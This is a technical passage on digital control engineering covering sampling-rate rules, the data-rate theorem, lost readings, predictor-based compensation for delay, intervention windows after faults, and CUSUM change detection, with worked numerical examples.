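Wittenmark and colleagues show how a digital controller performs worse as it samples more slowly. Their plant is a disk-drive arm, which behaves as a double integrator. They design a continuous controller that puts all the closed-loop poles at 1 radian a second from the origin, then convert it into a program that runs once every sampling period. The closed-loop period, the time a wave at 1 radian a second takes to complete a cycle, is 6.3 seconds.

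With a reading every 0.1 seconds, or 63 per closed-loop period, the difference from the continuous controller is negligible. At 0.3 seconds, or 21 readings, the arm overshoots slightly more and takes a little longer to settle. At 1.4 seconds the loop is unstable, even with 4.5 readings per closed-loop period. Their equations give a stability limit at a sampling period of 1 second, or 6.3 readings per closed-loop period.

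A controller designed for slow sampling can do much better. With readings still 1.4 seconds apart, Wittenmark and colleagues calculate new coefficients that bring the arm to its target in two samples, using the same maximum command as the continuous controller. But a disturbance that occurs just after a reading goes undetected for almost 1.4 seconds.

Textbook rules for the sampling rate differ partly because they use different measures of a loop's speed. In a textbook on real-time computing, Liu (2000) recommends 10 to 20 readings in the time the plant takes to get close to a new target, which is about 20 to 40 per cycle at the bandwidth frequency. Course notes in NPTEL's *Design of Sampled Data Control Systems* recommend 8 to 10 per cycle of the closed-loop oscillation. Together, these rules give a range of roughly 10 to 40 readings per closed-loop period.

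Sample-and-hold adds a delay of half a sampling period, which explains why the rules fall in this range. At N readings per cycle, the delay adds 180/N degrees of lag, which is 18 degrees at 10 readings, 6 at 30 and 4.5 at 40. Below 10, this lag takes up a large part of an ordinary phase margin. Above 40, faster sampling reduces the lag only slightly and makes velocity estimates from successive readings noisier. An anti-aliasing filter can justify a higher rate, because faster sampling allows a faster filter with less lag.

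O'Reilly's *Performance of Digital Control Systems*, from a process-control textbook, gives the simpler rule that the sampling period should be below a tenth of the plant's dominant time constant. This works if the controller doesn't speed the plant up much. The controller for the oven in the previous section cuts the time constant from 100 seconds to 10. The rule uses the original 100 seconds, so it would allow a reading every 10 seconds, or about six per closed-loop period, which is too few.

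### The data-rate theorem

These rules assume that each reading is precise. Some links carry too few bits for precise readings, such as an acoustic link to an underwater vehicle or a radio channel shared by hundreds of sensors. The *data-rate theorem* gives the lowest data rate at which a controller can still stabilise the plant.

Take the one-line unstable plant x′ = px + u, and suppose the controller knows only that x lies somewhere in an interval of width w. After T seconds without news, the interval is e^(pT) times as wide. The sensor then divides it into 2^R equal parts and sends R bits to identify the part that contains the state. The new width is

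w × e^(pT)/2^R

The controller can steer the middle of the interval to the target, but steering doesn't narrow the interval, because the same command moves every possible state by the same amount. The width shrinks only if 2^R is greater than e^(pT), which means

R/T > p/ln 2

The right-hand side is in bits per second. Since the doubling time is (ln 2)/p, the minimum is one bit per doubling time.

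No coding scheme can get below this limit. After n messages of R bits, the controller has received one of at most 2^(nR) possible sequences, so it can have issued at most that many different series of commands. Without control, the range of possible plant states would have grown by a factor of e^(npT) over the same time. Each series of commands can bring only a fixed width of that range back near the target, so if the range grows faster than the number of possible series, the controller can't bring some states back.

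In the early 2000s, Girish Nair and Robin Evans, and separately Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, proved versions of this for linear plants with many state variables. *Effects of Time Delay on Feedback Stabilisation over Signal-to-Noise Ratio Constrained Channels* (Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg, 2005) gives the general minimum as the sum of the real parts of the unstable poles, divided by ln 2. Stable poles add nothing to it, because uncertainty about their modes shrinks without any messages. A talk at LCCC, a control research centre at Lund University, summarised the idea loosely by saying that the channel has to compensate for the expansion of the state during communication.

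### What a sufficient data rate doesn't guarantee

The minimum data rate is very low for most machines. The X-29, with an unstable pole of 6 per second, needed at least 8.7 bits a second. Forty 12-bit readings a second would have given its flight computer about 55 times that much, yet the design teams still couldn't meet the required phase margin.

A data rate high enough for stability can still give poor performance. If disturbances add one unit of uncertainty during each doubling time, a sensor that sends 2 bits every doubling time keeps the uncertainty interval to 2 units just before each message. Sending 20 bits every ten doubling times gives the same data rate, but the interval reaches 1,024 units. At exactly one bit per doubling time, the interval grows without limit because there is no spare information to offset the disturbances. The margin above the minimum rate also limits how far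 feedback can reduce the effect of disturbances. The overview *Feedback control under data rate constraints* (2007) describes similar trade-offs between the data rate and how small the deviation eventually becomes.

A sensor with a fixed scale is not robust to disturbances that have no upper limit, because one will eventually push the state off the scale, however fine its divisions are. The scale therefore has to widen and narrow with the uncertainty. The sensor and controller also have to use the same scale, and one corrupted message can leave them using different ones.

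A known, constant delay doesn't change the minimum data rate. The interval widens by a factor of e^(pτ) before the command acts, but this factor doesn't compound from one message to the next. The controller still has to work with the extra uncertainty throughout.

Delay costs more when the feedback travels as a continuous signal over a noisy channel. Braslavsky and colleagues consider such a channel with a limit on the signal's power P relative to the noise intensity Φ. For a plant with one unstable pole and no right-half-plane zeros, an LTI controller can stabilise the loop only if

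P/Φ > 2p e^(2pτ)

With no delay, the minimum P/Φ is 2p. Shannon's formula for the capacity of such a channel with unlimited bandwidth is P/(2Φ ln 2) bits per second, which becomes p/ln 2 when P/Φ is 2p. The noisy analogue channel therefore has the same minimum in bits per second as the digital one.

Each doubling time of delay then multiplies the required signal power by four, so a delay of two doubling times requires 16 times the power and a delay of three requires 64 times. The required amplitude grows by the square root of that factor, e^(pτ), which is also the lower limit on the sensitivity peak. This much power is needed for stability alone, so a loop with a usable margin needs more.

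### When readings go missing

Readings can also fail to arrive. In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004) study a Kalman filter whose readings each have the same chance of arriving, independently of the others. The filter corrects its estimate as usual when a reading arrives, and otherwise carries the model's forecast forward.

They prove that there is a critical arrival probability, below which the expected squared error grows without limit. For the one-line plant it corresponds to a loss probability q of

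q = e^(−2pT)

and the expected squared error stays bounded only if the actual loss probability is lower. At one reading per doubling time, the loss probability has to stay below one quarter. At two readings per doubling time, it has to stay below one half.

The average squared error can grow without limit because long runs of lost readings, though rare, produce very large errors. The chance of losing n readings in a row is qⁿ, and the squared error grows by a factor of e^(2pTn) during that run. The contribution of such runs to the average is therefore proportional to (q e^(2pT))ⁿ. If q e^(2pT) is 1 or more, longer runs contribute at least as much as shorter ones, so the total has no limit.

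Sinopoli and colleagues simulate a plant whose deviation grows by a factor of 1.25 between readings, which puts the critical arrival probability at 0.36. The estimation error grows far more in a run with an arrival probability of 0.3 than in one at 0.4.

An estimate can be accurate most of the time even when its average error covariance is unbounded. At one reading per doubling time and a loss probability of 0.3, the average is unbounded, but at least one of the last three readings has arrived 97% of the time. Shi, Epstein and Murray (2010), in *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network*, therefore calculate the probability that the error covariance stays below a chosen bound. This probability is often more useful for deciding whether a loop is safe, because even a bounded average can hide occasional large errors.

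The threshold is exact for plants with a single unstable pole. With several unstable poles, the fastest-growing mode gives only a lower limit on the arrival probability the filter needs. For example, suppose a sensor reads the position of a growing oscillation every quarter of a cycle. Every other reading gives information about the starting position, and the readings in between give information about the starting velocity. The observer needs both kinds, so a second reading of one kind can't replace a lost reading of the other. Park and Sahai, in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering*, show that varying the sampling times at random breaks up such patterns, so that the fastest-growing mode alone sets the threshold.

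The average data rate can also mislead when readings are lost. Suppose a sensor sends 16 bits every doubling time and half of its messages disappear. On average, 8 bits get through per doubling time, eight times the minimum. But the loss rate of one half is above the one-quarter threshold, so the expected squared error still grows without limit. Lecture slides from LCCC use this kind of channel to show that Shannon capacity isn't enough to judge whether a link can stabilise a plant.

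*Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) extends the data-rate theorem to links whose rate changes over time. For the one-line plant, the condition for stability follows directly from the interval argument. The squared width of the interval changes by a factor of e^(2pT)/2^(2R) with each message, and if R varies at random, the average of this factor must be below 1. If R is constant, this condition reduces to the original data-rate theorem. If each reading is either perfectly precise or lost, it gives the loss threshold.

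### The longest gap, and sending only when needed

Messages on a shared network may arrive at irregular times. The *maximum allowable transfer interval* is the longest gap between successive messages for which a designer can guarantee stability, no matter how the gaps vary below that length.

For the one-line plant it is easy to calculate. Suppose the controller receives a precise reading, immediately sets u to −k times that reading and holds it for T seconds. Over that time the deviation changes by a factor of

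e^(pT) − (k/p)(e^(pT) − 1)

For k > p, this factor is 1 at T = 0 and falls as T grows. The loop is stable as long as it stays above −1, which gives

T < (1/p) ln((k + p)/(k − p))

The limit is 2.3 doubling times at k = 1.5p, 1.6 at k = 2p and 0.58 at k = 5p. A stronger correction needs more frequent readings because the held command overshoots the target sooner. For plants with more states, the interval designers can prove safe is usually shorter than the one the loop would tolerate.

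In *event-triggered sampling*, the sensor keeps measuring but sends a reading only when the deviation, or the controller's error in estimating it, passes a threshold, so the gaps between readings are irregular. If a correction leaves the deviation at an eighth of the threshold, and no further correction or disturbance follows, the deviation takes three doubling times to trigger the next message. The sensor sends more often when disturbances are frequent, which may be when other sensors on the same network are also sending more.

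Silence is informative in such a scheme because it means the threshold hasn't been passed. An event-triggered loop can therefore sometimes send fewer than one bit per doubling time, because the timing of the messages carries the rest of the information. But silence can also mean that the sensor has failed or a message was lost. To let the controller distinguish these faults from normal silence, the sensor can send a reading after a fixed time even if the threshold hasn't been passed. The maximum allowable transfer interval gives an upper limit for that time.

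### Choosing a rate for a plant that doubles every 10 seconds

Suppose a deviation in the one-line plant doubles every 10 seconds, so p is 0.069 per second. Measuring, calculating and acting take 1 second in total. A nearby pump shakes the sensor twice a second, and a filter with a time constant of 1 second cuts the resulting ripple to 8% of its size.

Åström's formula suggests a gain crossover frequency of 2.45p, or 0.17 radians a second, which requires k = 2.65p. One cycle at that frequency takes 37 seconds. The table shows what each rule determines and the result for this plant.

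| Rule | Question it answers | Result for this plant |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling theorem | Could a fast ripple pass for a slow drift? | With readings every 2 seconds, any ripple with a period under 4 seconds could |
| Readings per closed-loop period | Will the digital controller work about as well as a continuous one? | Yes, with a reading every 0.9 to 3.7 seconds |
| Data-rate theorem | Is there enough information to stabilise the plant at all? | Yes, above 0.1 bits a second |
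| Loss threshold | Does the expected squared error stay bounded? | With readings every 2 seconds, yes if fewer than 76% go missing at random |
| Maximum allowable transfer interval | How long can a gap between readings be? | 11 seconds, ignoring other delays |
| Event trigger | Does the sensor need to send this reading? | Only if the deviation or estimation error has passed the threshold, or the time limit has run out |

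The second rule is the most demanding here, so it should determine the rate. Adding half a sampling period to the 2 seconds of other delay and lag gives:

| Time between readings (s) | Total delay (s) | Phase margin | Delay margin (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 46° | 4.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 39° | 4.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 24° | 2.5 |

A reading every 2 seconds is a reasonable choice, giving pτ = 0.21 and a sensitivity peak of about 1.9. Sampling four times as often would add only 7 degrees of phase margin, while a reading every 5 seconds would leave less than the 30 degrees that textbooks recommend. The filter is essential because the pump completes four cycles between readings, so without the filter its ripple would look like a constant offset. With 8 bits per reading, the sensor sends 4 bits a second, 40 times the minimum.

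If the network loses 10% of the readings at random, the loop is far below the loss threshold, but the network will still lose five or more readings in a row about once every 2.6 days. Five losses in a row leave a 12-second gap, slightly over the maximum allowable transfer interval. Ignoring the other delays, the command held during that gap would push a deviation past the target to about 1.14 times its original size on the other side. One such swing may be harmless, but long gaps will be much more common if losses come in bursts, and measuring more often won't help while the link is down.

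## Compensating for delay by prediction

If a delay can't be shortened, a controller can compensate by predicting the state the plant will be in when each correction arrives and basing the correction on that state. This requires a known delay, a good model of the plant and a record of the commands sent but not yet received.

### Acting on the predicted state

Take the one-line plant with a delay τ between sending a command and its effect:

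x′(t) = p x(t) + u(t − τ)

Everything that will act on the plant over the next τ seconds, apart from new disturbances, is already in transit. Solving the equation forward therefore gives a forecast:

x̂(t + τ) = e^(pτ) x(t) + ∫ e^(p(t−θ)) u(θ) dθ, with θ running from t − τ to t

The first term is what the current deviation would become if it grew uncorrected for τ seconds. The integral adds the effect of each command sent in the last τ seconds. If the measurements are also delayed, the prediction must cover the total delay around the loop.

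Now let the controller send u(t) = −k x̂(t + τ). To find the poles, try signals proportional to e^(λt), with sizes X for the deviation and U for the command. The plant and the controller give

(λ − p)X = e^(−λτ) U

U = −k [e^(pτ) X + (1 − e^(pτ) e^(−λτ)) U/(λ − p)]

Substituting the first line into the second cancels both terms that contain e^(−λτ). This leaves λ = p − k, the same single pole as in a loop with no delay. Without the predictor, the equation would be λ = p − k e^(−λτ), which has infinitely many solutions.

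In the shower, where p is zero, the forecast is the temperature the bather feels plus all the heat already ordered and still in the pipe. With a 5-second pipe and k = 0.2, the bather who ignored the pipe overshot by 5 degrees. A bather who counts it eases off as the ordered heat builds up. The water stays 10 degrees too cold for 5 seconds, is 3.7 degrees too cold after 10, and never gets too hot. (A bather who can't keep count can turn the tap once and wait.)

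Even with a predictor, the first correction arrives only after the full delay τ. If p is 0.1 per second and τ is 10 seconds, pτ is 1 and plain proportional control fails. With a predictor and k = 0.3, a deviation of 1 grows to 2.7 before the first command arrives, then falls back to 1 in about 5 seconds and keeps shrinking.

### The Smith predictor

Otto Smith published the first controller of this kind in 1957. The *Smith predictor* runs two copies of a plant model on the same commands, one with the delay and one without. It takes the measurement, adds the output of the undelayed copy and subtracts the output of the delayed one. If the model is exact and nothing disturbs the plant, the delayed copy's output cancels the measurement, and the controller acts on the undelayed copy's output. The designer can then tune the controller as if there were no delay, and the plant follows commands as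 it would in the delay-free design, but τ seconds later.

Compensating for delay by prediction suits slow, stable processes. MathWorks' *Control of Processes with Long Dead Time* uses an example with a delay of 93.9 seconds and a time constant of 40.2 seconds, and describes it as representative of many chemical processes.

The original form fails for unstable plants, and the one-line plant shows why. Call the undelayed copy m, so that m′ = pm + u, and let d be a disturbance acting on the real plant. The mismatch between the measurement and the delayed copy is v(t) = x(t) − m(t − τ), and it obeys

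v′ = pv + d

No command appears in this equation, so nothing the controller does can stop v from growing. The Smith predictor feeds m(t) + v(t) to the controller, although the correct forecast is m(t) + e^(pτ) v(t). After a brief disturbance the controller drives m + v towards zero, which leaves a real deviation of

x(t) = v(t) − v(t − τ)

On an unstable plant, this difference grows as e^(pt). On an integrating plant, it vanishes after a brief push, but a constant push d leaves a permanent offset of dτ, even if the controller also acts on the accumulated error.

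Mirkin (2024), in *Time Delays in Control Systems*, reaches the same conclusion for plants in general, because the plant's poles remain in the loop's response to disturbances. *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay* (2022) makes the same point by noting that the plant's poles become zeros of the compensator. It adds that a single integrator is the exception.

Hajdu and Insperger (2014) show in *Demonstration of the sensitivity of the Smith predictor to parameter uncertainties* that the predictor's failure to stabilise an unstable plant holds only when its model matches the plant. They stabilised an unstable plant by giving the predictor a badly wrong model, one that described a stable plant. But with a model that wrong, the predictor contributes very little and the loop works as ordinary delayed feedback, so they see limited practical use in this method.

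Their results for an undamped oscillator matter more to a designer. If the model overestimates the oscillator's stiffness even slightly, the range of workable gains shrinks to a tiny region near zero, but a slight underestimate doesn't have this effect. With damping of about 3.5%, the loop tolerates small errors, but the workable range still shrinks sharply as the overestimate grows from 10% to 12%.

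### Finite spectrum assignment and Artstein's reduction

Keiji Watanabe and Masami Itō later repaired the Smith predictor by changing the undelayed model. For the one-line plant, the repair amounts to multiplying m by e^(−pτ), so the controller receives

v(t) + e^(−pτ) m(t) = e^(−pτ) [m(t) + e^(pτ) v(t)]

This is the correct forecast, scaled down by a constant that the designer can make up in the gain.

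Others had derived the same controller from the state equations. For a plant with several states, x′(t) = Ax(t) + Bu(t − τ), the forecast has the same form as before, with the matrix A in place of p. Manitius and Olbrot (1979), in *Finite spectrum assignment problem for systems with delays*, looked for feedback that gives the closed loop a finite number of poles, placed where the designer chooses. Feeding back −K times the forecast does this, and the poles are the eigenvalues of A − BK. If the sensors don't measure the whole state, an observer can supply the starting point for the forecast. According to Mirkin, the only poles this adds are the observer's, which are the eigenvalues of A − LC, so the separation principle still holds despite the delay.

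The forecast depends only on commands from the last τ seconds, so old errors can't build up in it as long as the computer recalculates the integral over that window each time. Running an unstable model continuously and subtracting its past output is mathematically equivalent, but rounding errors then grow without limit. Engineers therefore approximate the integral, and *Reduced-order Smith predictor for state feedback control with guaranteed stability* (2025) gives one way to do this without losing stability.

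Artstein (1982), in *Linear systems with delayed controls*, extended earlier work by Kwon and Pearson and changed the variable instead of the controller. For the one-line plant, the new variable is the forecast divided by its growth:

z(t) = e^(−pτ) x̂(t + τ)

Differentiating it makes the delayed command drop out:

z′(t) = p z(t) + e^(−pτ) u(t)

This plant has no delay, so any standard method of controller design works for it. The factor e^(−pτ) is the strength of a command relative to the current deviation. At pτ = 2, a command has 14% of the effect it would have without the delay.

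Finite spectrum assignment relies on counting poles, which requires a constant delay. Artstein's method works directly in the time domain, so it also covers delays that vary and plants whose inputs have different delays. But when the delay varies, the controller needs a value for the time when its current command will take effect, which depends on the future delay. *Predictor-Based Output-Feedback Control of Linear Systems with Time-Varying Input and Measurement Delays* (2026) notes that this time can't be calculated exactly for most delay patterns, and approximates it with a neural network.

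### Krstic's extensions

Miroslav Krstic and colleagues treat the delay as a pipe along which commands travel at constant speed, and count the contents of the pipe as part of the plant's state. They can then prove stability by showing that a single energy-like quantity, a *Lyapunov function*, shrinks for the plant and pipe together. This kind of proof can still hold despite imperfections. *Delay-Robustness of Linear Predictor Feedback Without Restriction on Delay Rate* (2012) cites Krstic's papers from 2008 to 2010, which deal in turn with errors in the assumed delay, varying delays and nonlinear plants.

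There is usually no formula for predicting a nonlinear plant's state, so the controller has to simulate the model across the delay before each command. The theory assumes that the plant's state can't become infinite before the first command reaches it. Later researchers extended predictors to random delays and to delays that depend on the plant's state, as *Multi-layer Predictor Feedback Design for Nonlinear Integro-Differential Equations with State-dependent Input Delays* (2026) recounts.

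### One known delay or a range of delays

A predictor is built for one known delay, so the 2/p limit that Middleton and Miller proved for a whole range of delays doesn't apply to it. But the real delay may differ from the one it was built for, and we can calculate how large a difference the loop is guaranteed to tolerate.

For the predictor loop, the closed-loop response T to a wave of frequency ω has size

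k e^(pτ)/√(ω² + (k − p)²)

which is always less than k e^(pτ)/ω. A delay error of δ changes the returning wave by at most a fraction ωδ. The test that Ringh and colleagues build on multiplies the two, and it guarantees stability when

δ < e^(−pτ)/k

If p is again 0.1 per second, 2/p is 20 seconds. For a predictor built for exactly that delay with k = 0.3, the formula guarantees stability for delay errors up to 0.45 seconds. Solving the loop's equation exactly gives a limit of 0.46 seconds, so a delay half a second longer or shorter than 20 seconds makes the loop unstable. Losing 9% of the actuator's strength also makes it unstable.

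Linear controllers that change with time are also not subject to the 2/p limit, but Mirkin considers the known strategy "not quite practical" because it depends on estimating and predicting the state in finite time.

Prediction can also hide fragility in plants that aren't unstable. Mirkin gives the example of a Smith predictor on an integrating plant. As the gain rises, the delay margin falls towards zero, even though the gain margin stays above 2 and the phase margin above 60 degrees, which most textbooks would accept. When kτ, the gain times the delay, is just under 3, the delay could rise by 140% before the loop became unstable. A minute increase in gain then creates a second crossover at more than six times the frequency of the first, and the delay margin drops to 67%. A designer can easily raise the gain too far because the delay no longer limits the loop's apparent bandwidth.

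### How prediction errors grow

When the state of an unstable plant is predicted across a delay τ, any error in the measured state grows by a factor of e^(pτ). The same factor sets the lowest possible sensitivity peak.

Disturbances that arrive during the delay add to this, because no forecast can include them. If they are random with intensity σ², one that strikes s seconds before the command lands has grown by e^(ps) by then. Adding up the squares over the whole delay gives the variance of the forecast error:

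σ² (e^(2pτ) − 1)/(2p)

Errors in the model also cause errors in the forecast. If the designer underestimates p by 10%, the growth term is too small by a factor of e^(−0.1pτ), so at pτ = 2 the forecast is about 18% too low. The last column of the table gives the guaranteed tolerance from the formula above.

| pτ | Growth of a measurement error | Typical error from disturbances, in units of σ/√p | Forecast too low by, if p is underestimated by 10% | Delay error certain to be safe at k = 3p, as a share of τ |
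|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 3% | 73% |
| 0.69 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 7% | 24% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 10% | 12% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 18% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 20 | 14 | 26% | 0.6% |

The 18% error applies when no commands are in transit, and the relative error can be much larger when some are. Suppose a steady command is holding the plant at a deviation of 1, with pτ = 2. The correct forecast is 7.39 from growth minus 6.39 from the commands, which is 1. If p is underestimated by 10%, the forecast is 6.05 minus 5.61, or 0.44, which is 56% too low. Because the forecast is a small difference between two large numbers, a modest error in either can cause a large relative error in the result.

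Nonlinear plants behave similarly. *Stabilization of nonlinear systems with unknown delays* (Bhan, Krstic and Shi, 2025) bounds how much a forecast can change when its inputs change slightly. The bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the product of the delay and the steepness of the plant's equations. This is a worst case, and a particular plant may do better. Forecast errors do far less harm in a stable plant, because they shrink along with the plant's deviations.

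### When the delay is uncertain

*An LMI Condition for the Robustness of Constant-Delay Linear Predictor Feedback* (2019) notes that most predictor designs assume the delay is known exactly at every moment. It uses a predictor built for one nominal delay and derives a computer-checkable condition for stability when the real delay is uncertain and varies over time.

Bhan and colleagues instead estimate the delay while the loop runs. They assume that the delay is constant and lies between known bounds, and they use a neural network to approximate the forecast. They prove that if the controller can measure the commands in transit, the state stays within a bound that depends on the network's error and the width of the delay range. If it can't, the proof holds only when the system starts near the target and the first guess of the delay is close to the true value. They tested the method in simulations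 of a protein network and a microbe culture, where the neural network was up to 15 times faster than a conventional calculation. The theory shows that an accurate enough network exists, but not how large it must be or how much data it needs.

When the plant and the delay are both unknown, a wrong delay can be mistaken for a poor model of the plant (*Robust Data-Driven Output Feedback for Systems With Unknown Input Delays*, 2026). The paper's method keeps every candidate delay that fits the data and looks for one controller that stabilises all of them. In an example with three candidates, it certifies such a controller without identifying the true delay. This goal is more cautious than prediction, and there may be no such controller if the candidates are far apart and the plant is fast.

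### Deciding whether to use a predictor

Before relying on a predictor, an engineer should run these checks:

1. Measure the delay in normal operation, many times, by sending a brief, distinctive command and timing the start of the response. Fitting the delay and the model together risks confusing one with the other. If the delay varies, holding every message until the longest delay has passed makes it steady, but multiplies forecast errors by a further e^(pΔ), where Δ is the added wait.
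2. Compare the model's forecasts with what the plant did τ seconds later, using records that played no part in building the model. Include periods of strong correction, when the relative error is largest.
3. Simulate the loop with the delay wrong by a stated amount in both directions. The amount should be at least the largest deviation found in the first step. Repeat with p and the actuator's strength wrong.
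4. Run the same simulations with an ordinary controller.

MathWorks compares a Smith predictor with an ordinary controller on its chemical process, using two altered versions of the process model. It finds both sensitive to the mismatch between model and process, so the predictor isn't necessarily more fragile.

Sometimes the comparison shows that a predictor isn't worth using. The plant in the previous section, whose deviation doubled every 10 seconds, has a pτ of only 0.21, and plain correction can tolerate another 4 seconds of delay. At a pτ of 2, the predictor may be the only linear controller that works, but the delay has to stay within a few per cent of its expected value, and few networks and no human operators have delays that consistent.

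## Detecting a fault in time to stop it

A *supervisor* is a person or program that watches an automated system and can correct, hold or stop it. Unlike the controllers described so far, which correct the plant all the time, a supervisor may act only once, after something has gone wrong.

After a fault occurs, detection lasts until the evidence is convincing, decision lasts until a person or a machine has chosen a response, and action lasts until the response takes effect. Together, these three stages have to be shorter than the *intervention window*, the time from the fault until recovery becomes impossible.

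### How long an unstable plant stays recoverable

As we saw with limited actuators, if the correction u can't exceed U in either direction, the plant x′ = px + u can recover only from deviations smaller than U/p.

If a fault leaves the plant uncorrected at a deviation x₀, the deviation grows as x₀e^(pt). Setting this equal to U/p and solving for t gives the window:

t = (1/p) ln(U/(p x₀))

Suppose a deviation starts at x₀, doubles every 10 seconds, and becomes too large for the actuator to correct at 100x₀. The window for stopping it is then about 66 seconds. An actuator ten times as strong raises the limit to 1,000x₀ but adds only about 33 seconds, because each doubling of strength extends the window by 10 seconds.

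An intervention at the last moment is also slow to work. If the deviation has reached a fraction f of the edge, full correction takes a time (1/p) ln(1/(1 − f)) to bring it back to zero. For this plant, that is 10 seconds from halfway to the edge but 66 seconds from 99% of the way, and a small disturbance during that time could push the plant past the edge. Planning to act by the halfway point shortens the window by only one doubling time.

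Most actuators take time to reach full strength. If the correction builds up steadily over a few seconds, counting half of that time as delay is accurate enough, provided the build-up takes less than about one doubling time.

A steady load also uses up authority. If it takes three quarters of U, the edge moves in to a quarter of its former distance and the window shortens by two doubling times. Kapasouris, Athans and Stein (1988), in *Design of Feedback Control Systems for Unstable Plants with Saturating Actuators*, propose a filter that limits how much authority the operator's commands can use and reserves the rest for disturbances. If the designer knows how large the disturbances can be, they can calculate how much to reserve, but no reserve is large enough for every disturbance.

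The 1986 accident at the Chernobyl nuclear plant shows how short the window can be. At low power, more steam in the reactor's cooling tubes strengthened the reaction, which made more steam. Stein estimates from the final rise in power that the reactor had an unstable pole of 1.5 to 2.0 per second, so deviations doubled in less than half a second. Even if the edge had been at 100 times the starting deviation, the window would have been two to three seconds. The automatic controller drove in all three available banks of control rods at maximum speed, but Stein calls this "too little control authority, applied too slowly."

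The operators had twice switched off automatic shutdown circuits that night. Stein argues that if those circuits had been working, the reactor would have had time to shut down safely, even quite late in the sequence of errors. He describes his account as a very simplified reading of a seminar on the accident.

### Steady damage and irreversible acts

On an integrating plant, a fault that adds d units a second reaches a limit X units away after X/d seconds. If a stuck valve fills a tank at 2 litres a second and the tank has room for 600 litres, someone has 5 minutes to close it. Ten times the room would give them 50 minutes, whereas ten times the authority added only 33 seconds on the unstable plant. A stable plant has no deadline if it settles short of the limit despite the fault.

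Some single acts do their harm too quickly for anyone to step in. Once a program has deleted the only copy of a file, detecting the mistake can prevent only the next deletion. Only a check made before the act can help, and it delays harmless acts as well. (The section on slow supervision returns to approval before an act.) A long series of such acts is more like the tank. If a faulty program sends one wrong payment a minute, nobody can recall the payments already sent, but the total loss grows in proportion to the time until someone stops the program.

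### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

A supervisor who waits for more evidence of a fault will raise fewer false alarms but respond later. In the 1920s and 1930s Walter Shewhart developed control charts for factories, which raise an alarm when a reading falls outside set limits. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive readings instead of using only the latest one, as *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) recounts.

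Page's test is called CUSUM, short for *cumulative sum*. Each reading gets a score, the natural logarithm of how much more likely that reading is with the fault than without it. The test keeps a running total of the scores, resets it to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold a:

W(n) = max(0, W(n − 1) + score of reading n)

Suppose the readings have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault raises their average from 0 to 1. The score of a reading y is then y − 0.5. Readings of 0.2, 1.4, 0.9, −0.3 and 2.1 score −0.3, 0.9, 0.4, −0.8 and 1.6, and the total goes 0, 0.9, 1.3, 0.5, 2.1. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the same rule for a shift of any size, subtracting half the shift one wants to catch.

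The reset keeps a long healthy period from building up a negative total that a fault would first have to cancel.

### The price of rare false alarms

Write γ for the average number of readings between false alarms, and I for the average score of a reading once the fault is present. I is the *information per sample*. When false alarms are rare, the average detection delay, in readings, is roughly

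ln γ / I

Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain where this comes from in *Beyond boundaries*. If nothing is wrong, a total started at any given reading and run without the reset has a chance of at most e^(−a) of ever reaching a. CUSUM in effect starts such a total at every reading and raises the alarm when the first of them reaches a, so the average time to a false alarm is at least e^a readings. Setting a = ln γ therefore keeps false alarms rare enough. After a fault, the total climbs by I per reading on average, so it takes about ln γ / I readings to reach the threshold.

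Proving that no other test does better is harder, because no single test has the shortest delay for every possible time of the fault. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, therefore judged tests by their average delay in the worst case, where the fault comes at the worst time and after the least helpful readings. For CUSUM, the worst case is a total of zero when the fault begins. Lorden proved that as false alarms become rarer, the fraction by which any test can improve on a delay of ln γ / I shrinks to zero. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard for any tolerated rate of false alarms.

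For a shift in the average of normally distributed readings, I is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations:

| Shift (standard deviations) | Information per sample | Delay with a false alarm every 1,000 samples | Delay with a false alarm every 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 55 | 111 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 14 | 28 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.9 |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay here, but halving the shift quadruples it. By comparison, a chart that tests each reading on its own would need about 55 samples on average to catch a shift of one standard deviation at the original false-alarm rate, and about 11,000 at the lower rate.

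The logarithm also means that watching many signals adds little delay. A thousand separate tests, each with a false alarm every million samples, together produce one every thousand samples. Restoring the overall rate to one in a million delays detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by another 14 samples.

The rule slightly overestimates CUSUM's delay. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) gives a correction of a roughly constant number of samples. For a shift of one standard deviation it is a little over 3, so the delays of 14 and 28 are closer to 10.5 and 24. SigmaXL, a statistics software company, computes an average delay of 10.4 samples for a chart with a false alarm every 465 samples, where the rule gives 12.3. Starting the total halfway to the threshold cuts the average delay to 6.4 samples if the fault is present from the start, and makes false alarms only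 slightly more frequent, at one every 430 samples. This is a sensible setting after a repair or a restart.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the rule to the moment a language model starts making things up. It estimates 3.5 units of information per token (a word or part of a word), so a detector that raises a false alarm every 100 tokens needs at least about 1.3 tokens to detect the onset. Most uses would require far fewer false alarms, but allowing only one per million tokens raises the minimum to only about 4 tokens. Both minimums depend on a simplified statistical model of the tokens, and the formula is least reliable when false alarms are frequent.

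### Meeting a deadline

A supervisor often knows how quickly a fault must be detected and wants to know how often false alarms will occur at that speed. *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* (Mei, 2006) studies this problem, fixing the detection delay and minimizing the frequency of false alarms. Solving the rule for the average time between false alarms gives γ = e^(In), where n is the number of samples available. For a shift of one standard deviation, false alarms occur about every 22,000 samples when n is 20 and about every 150 samples when n is 10.

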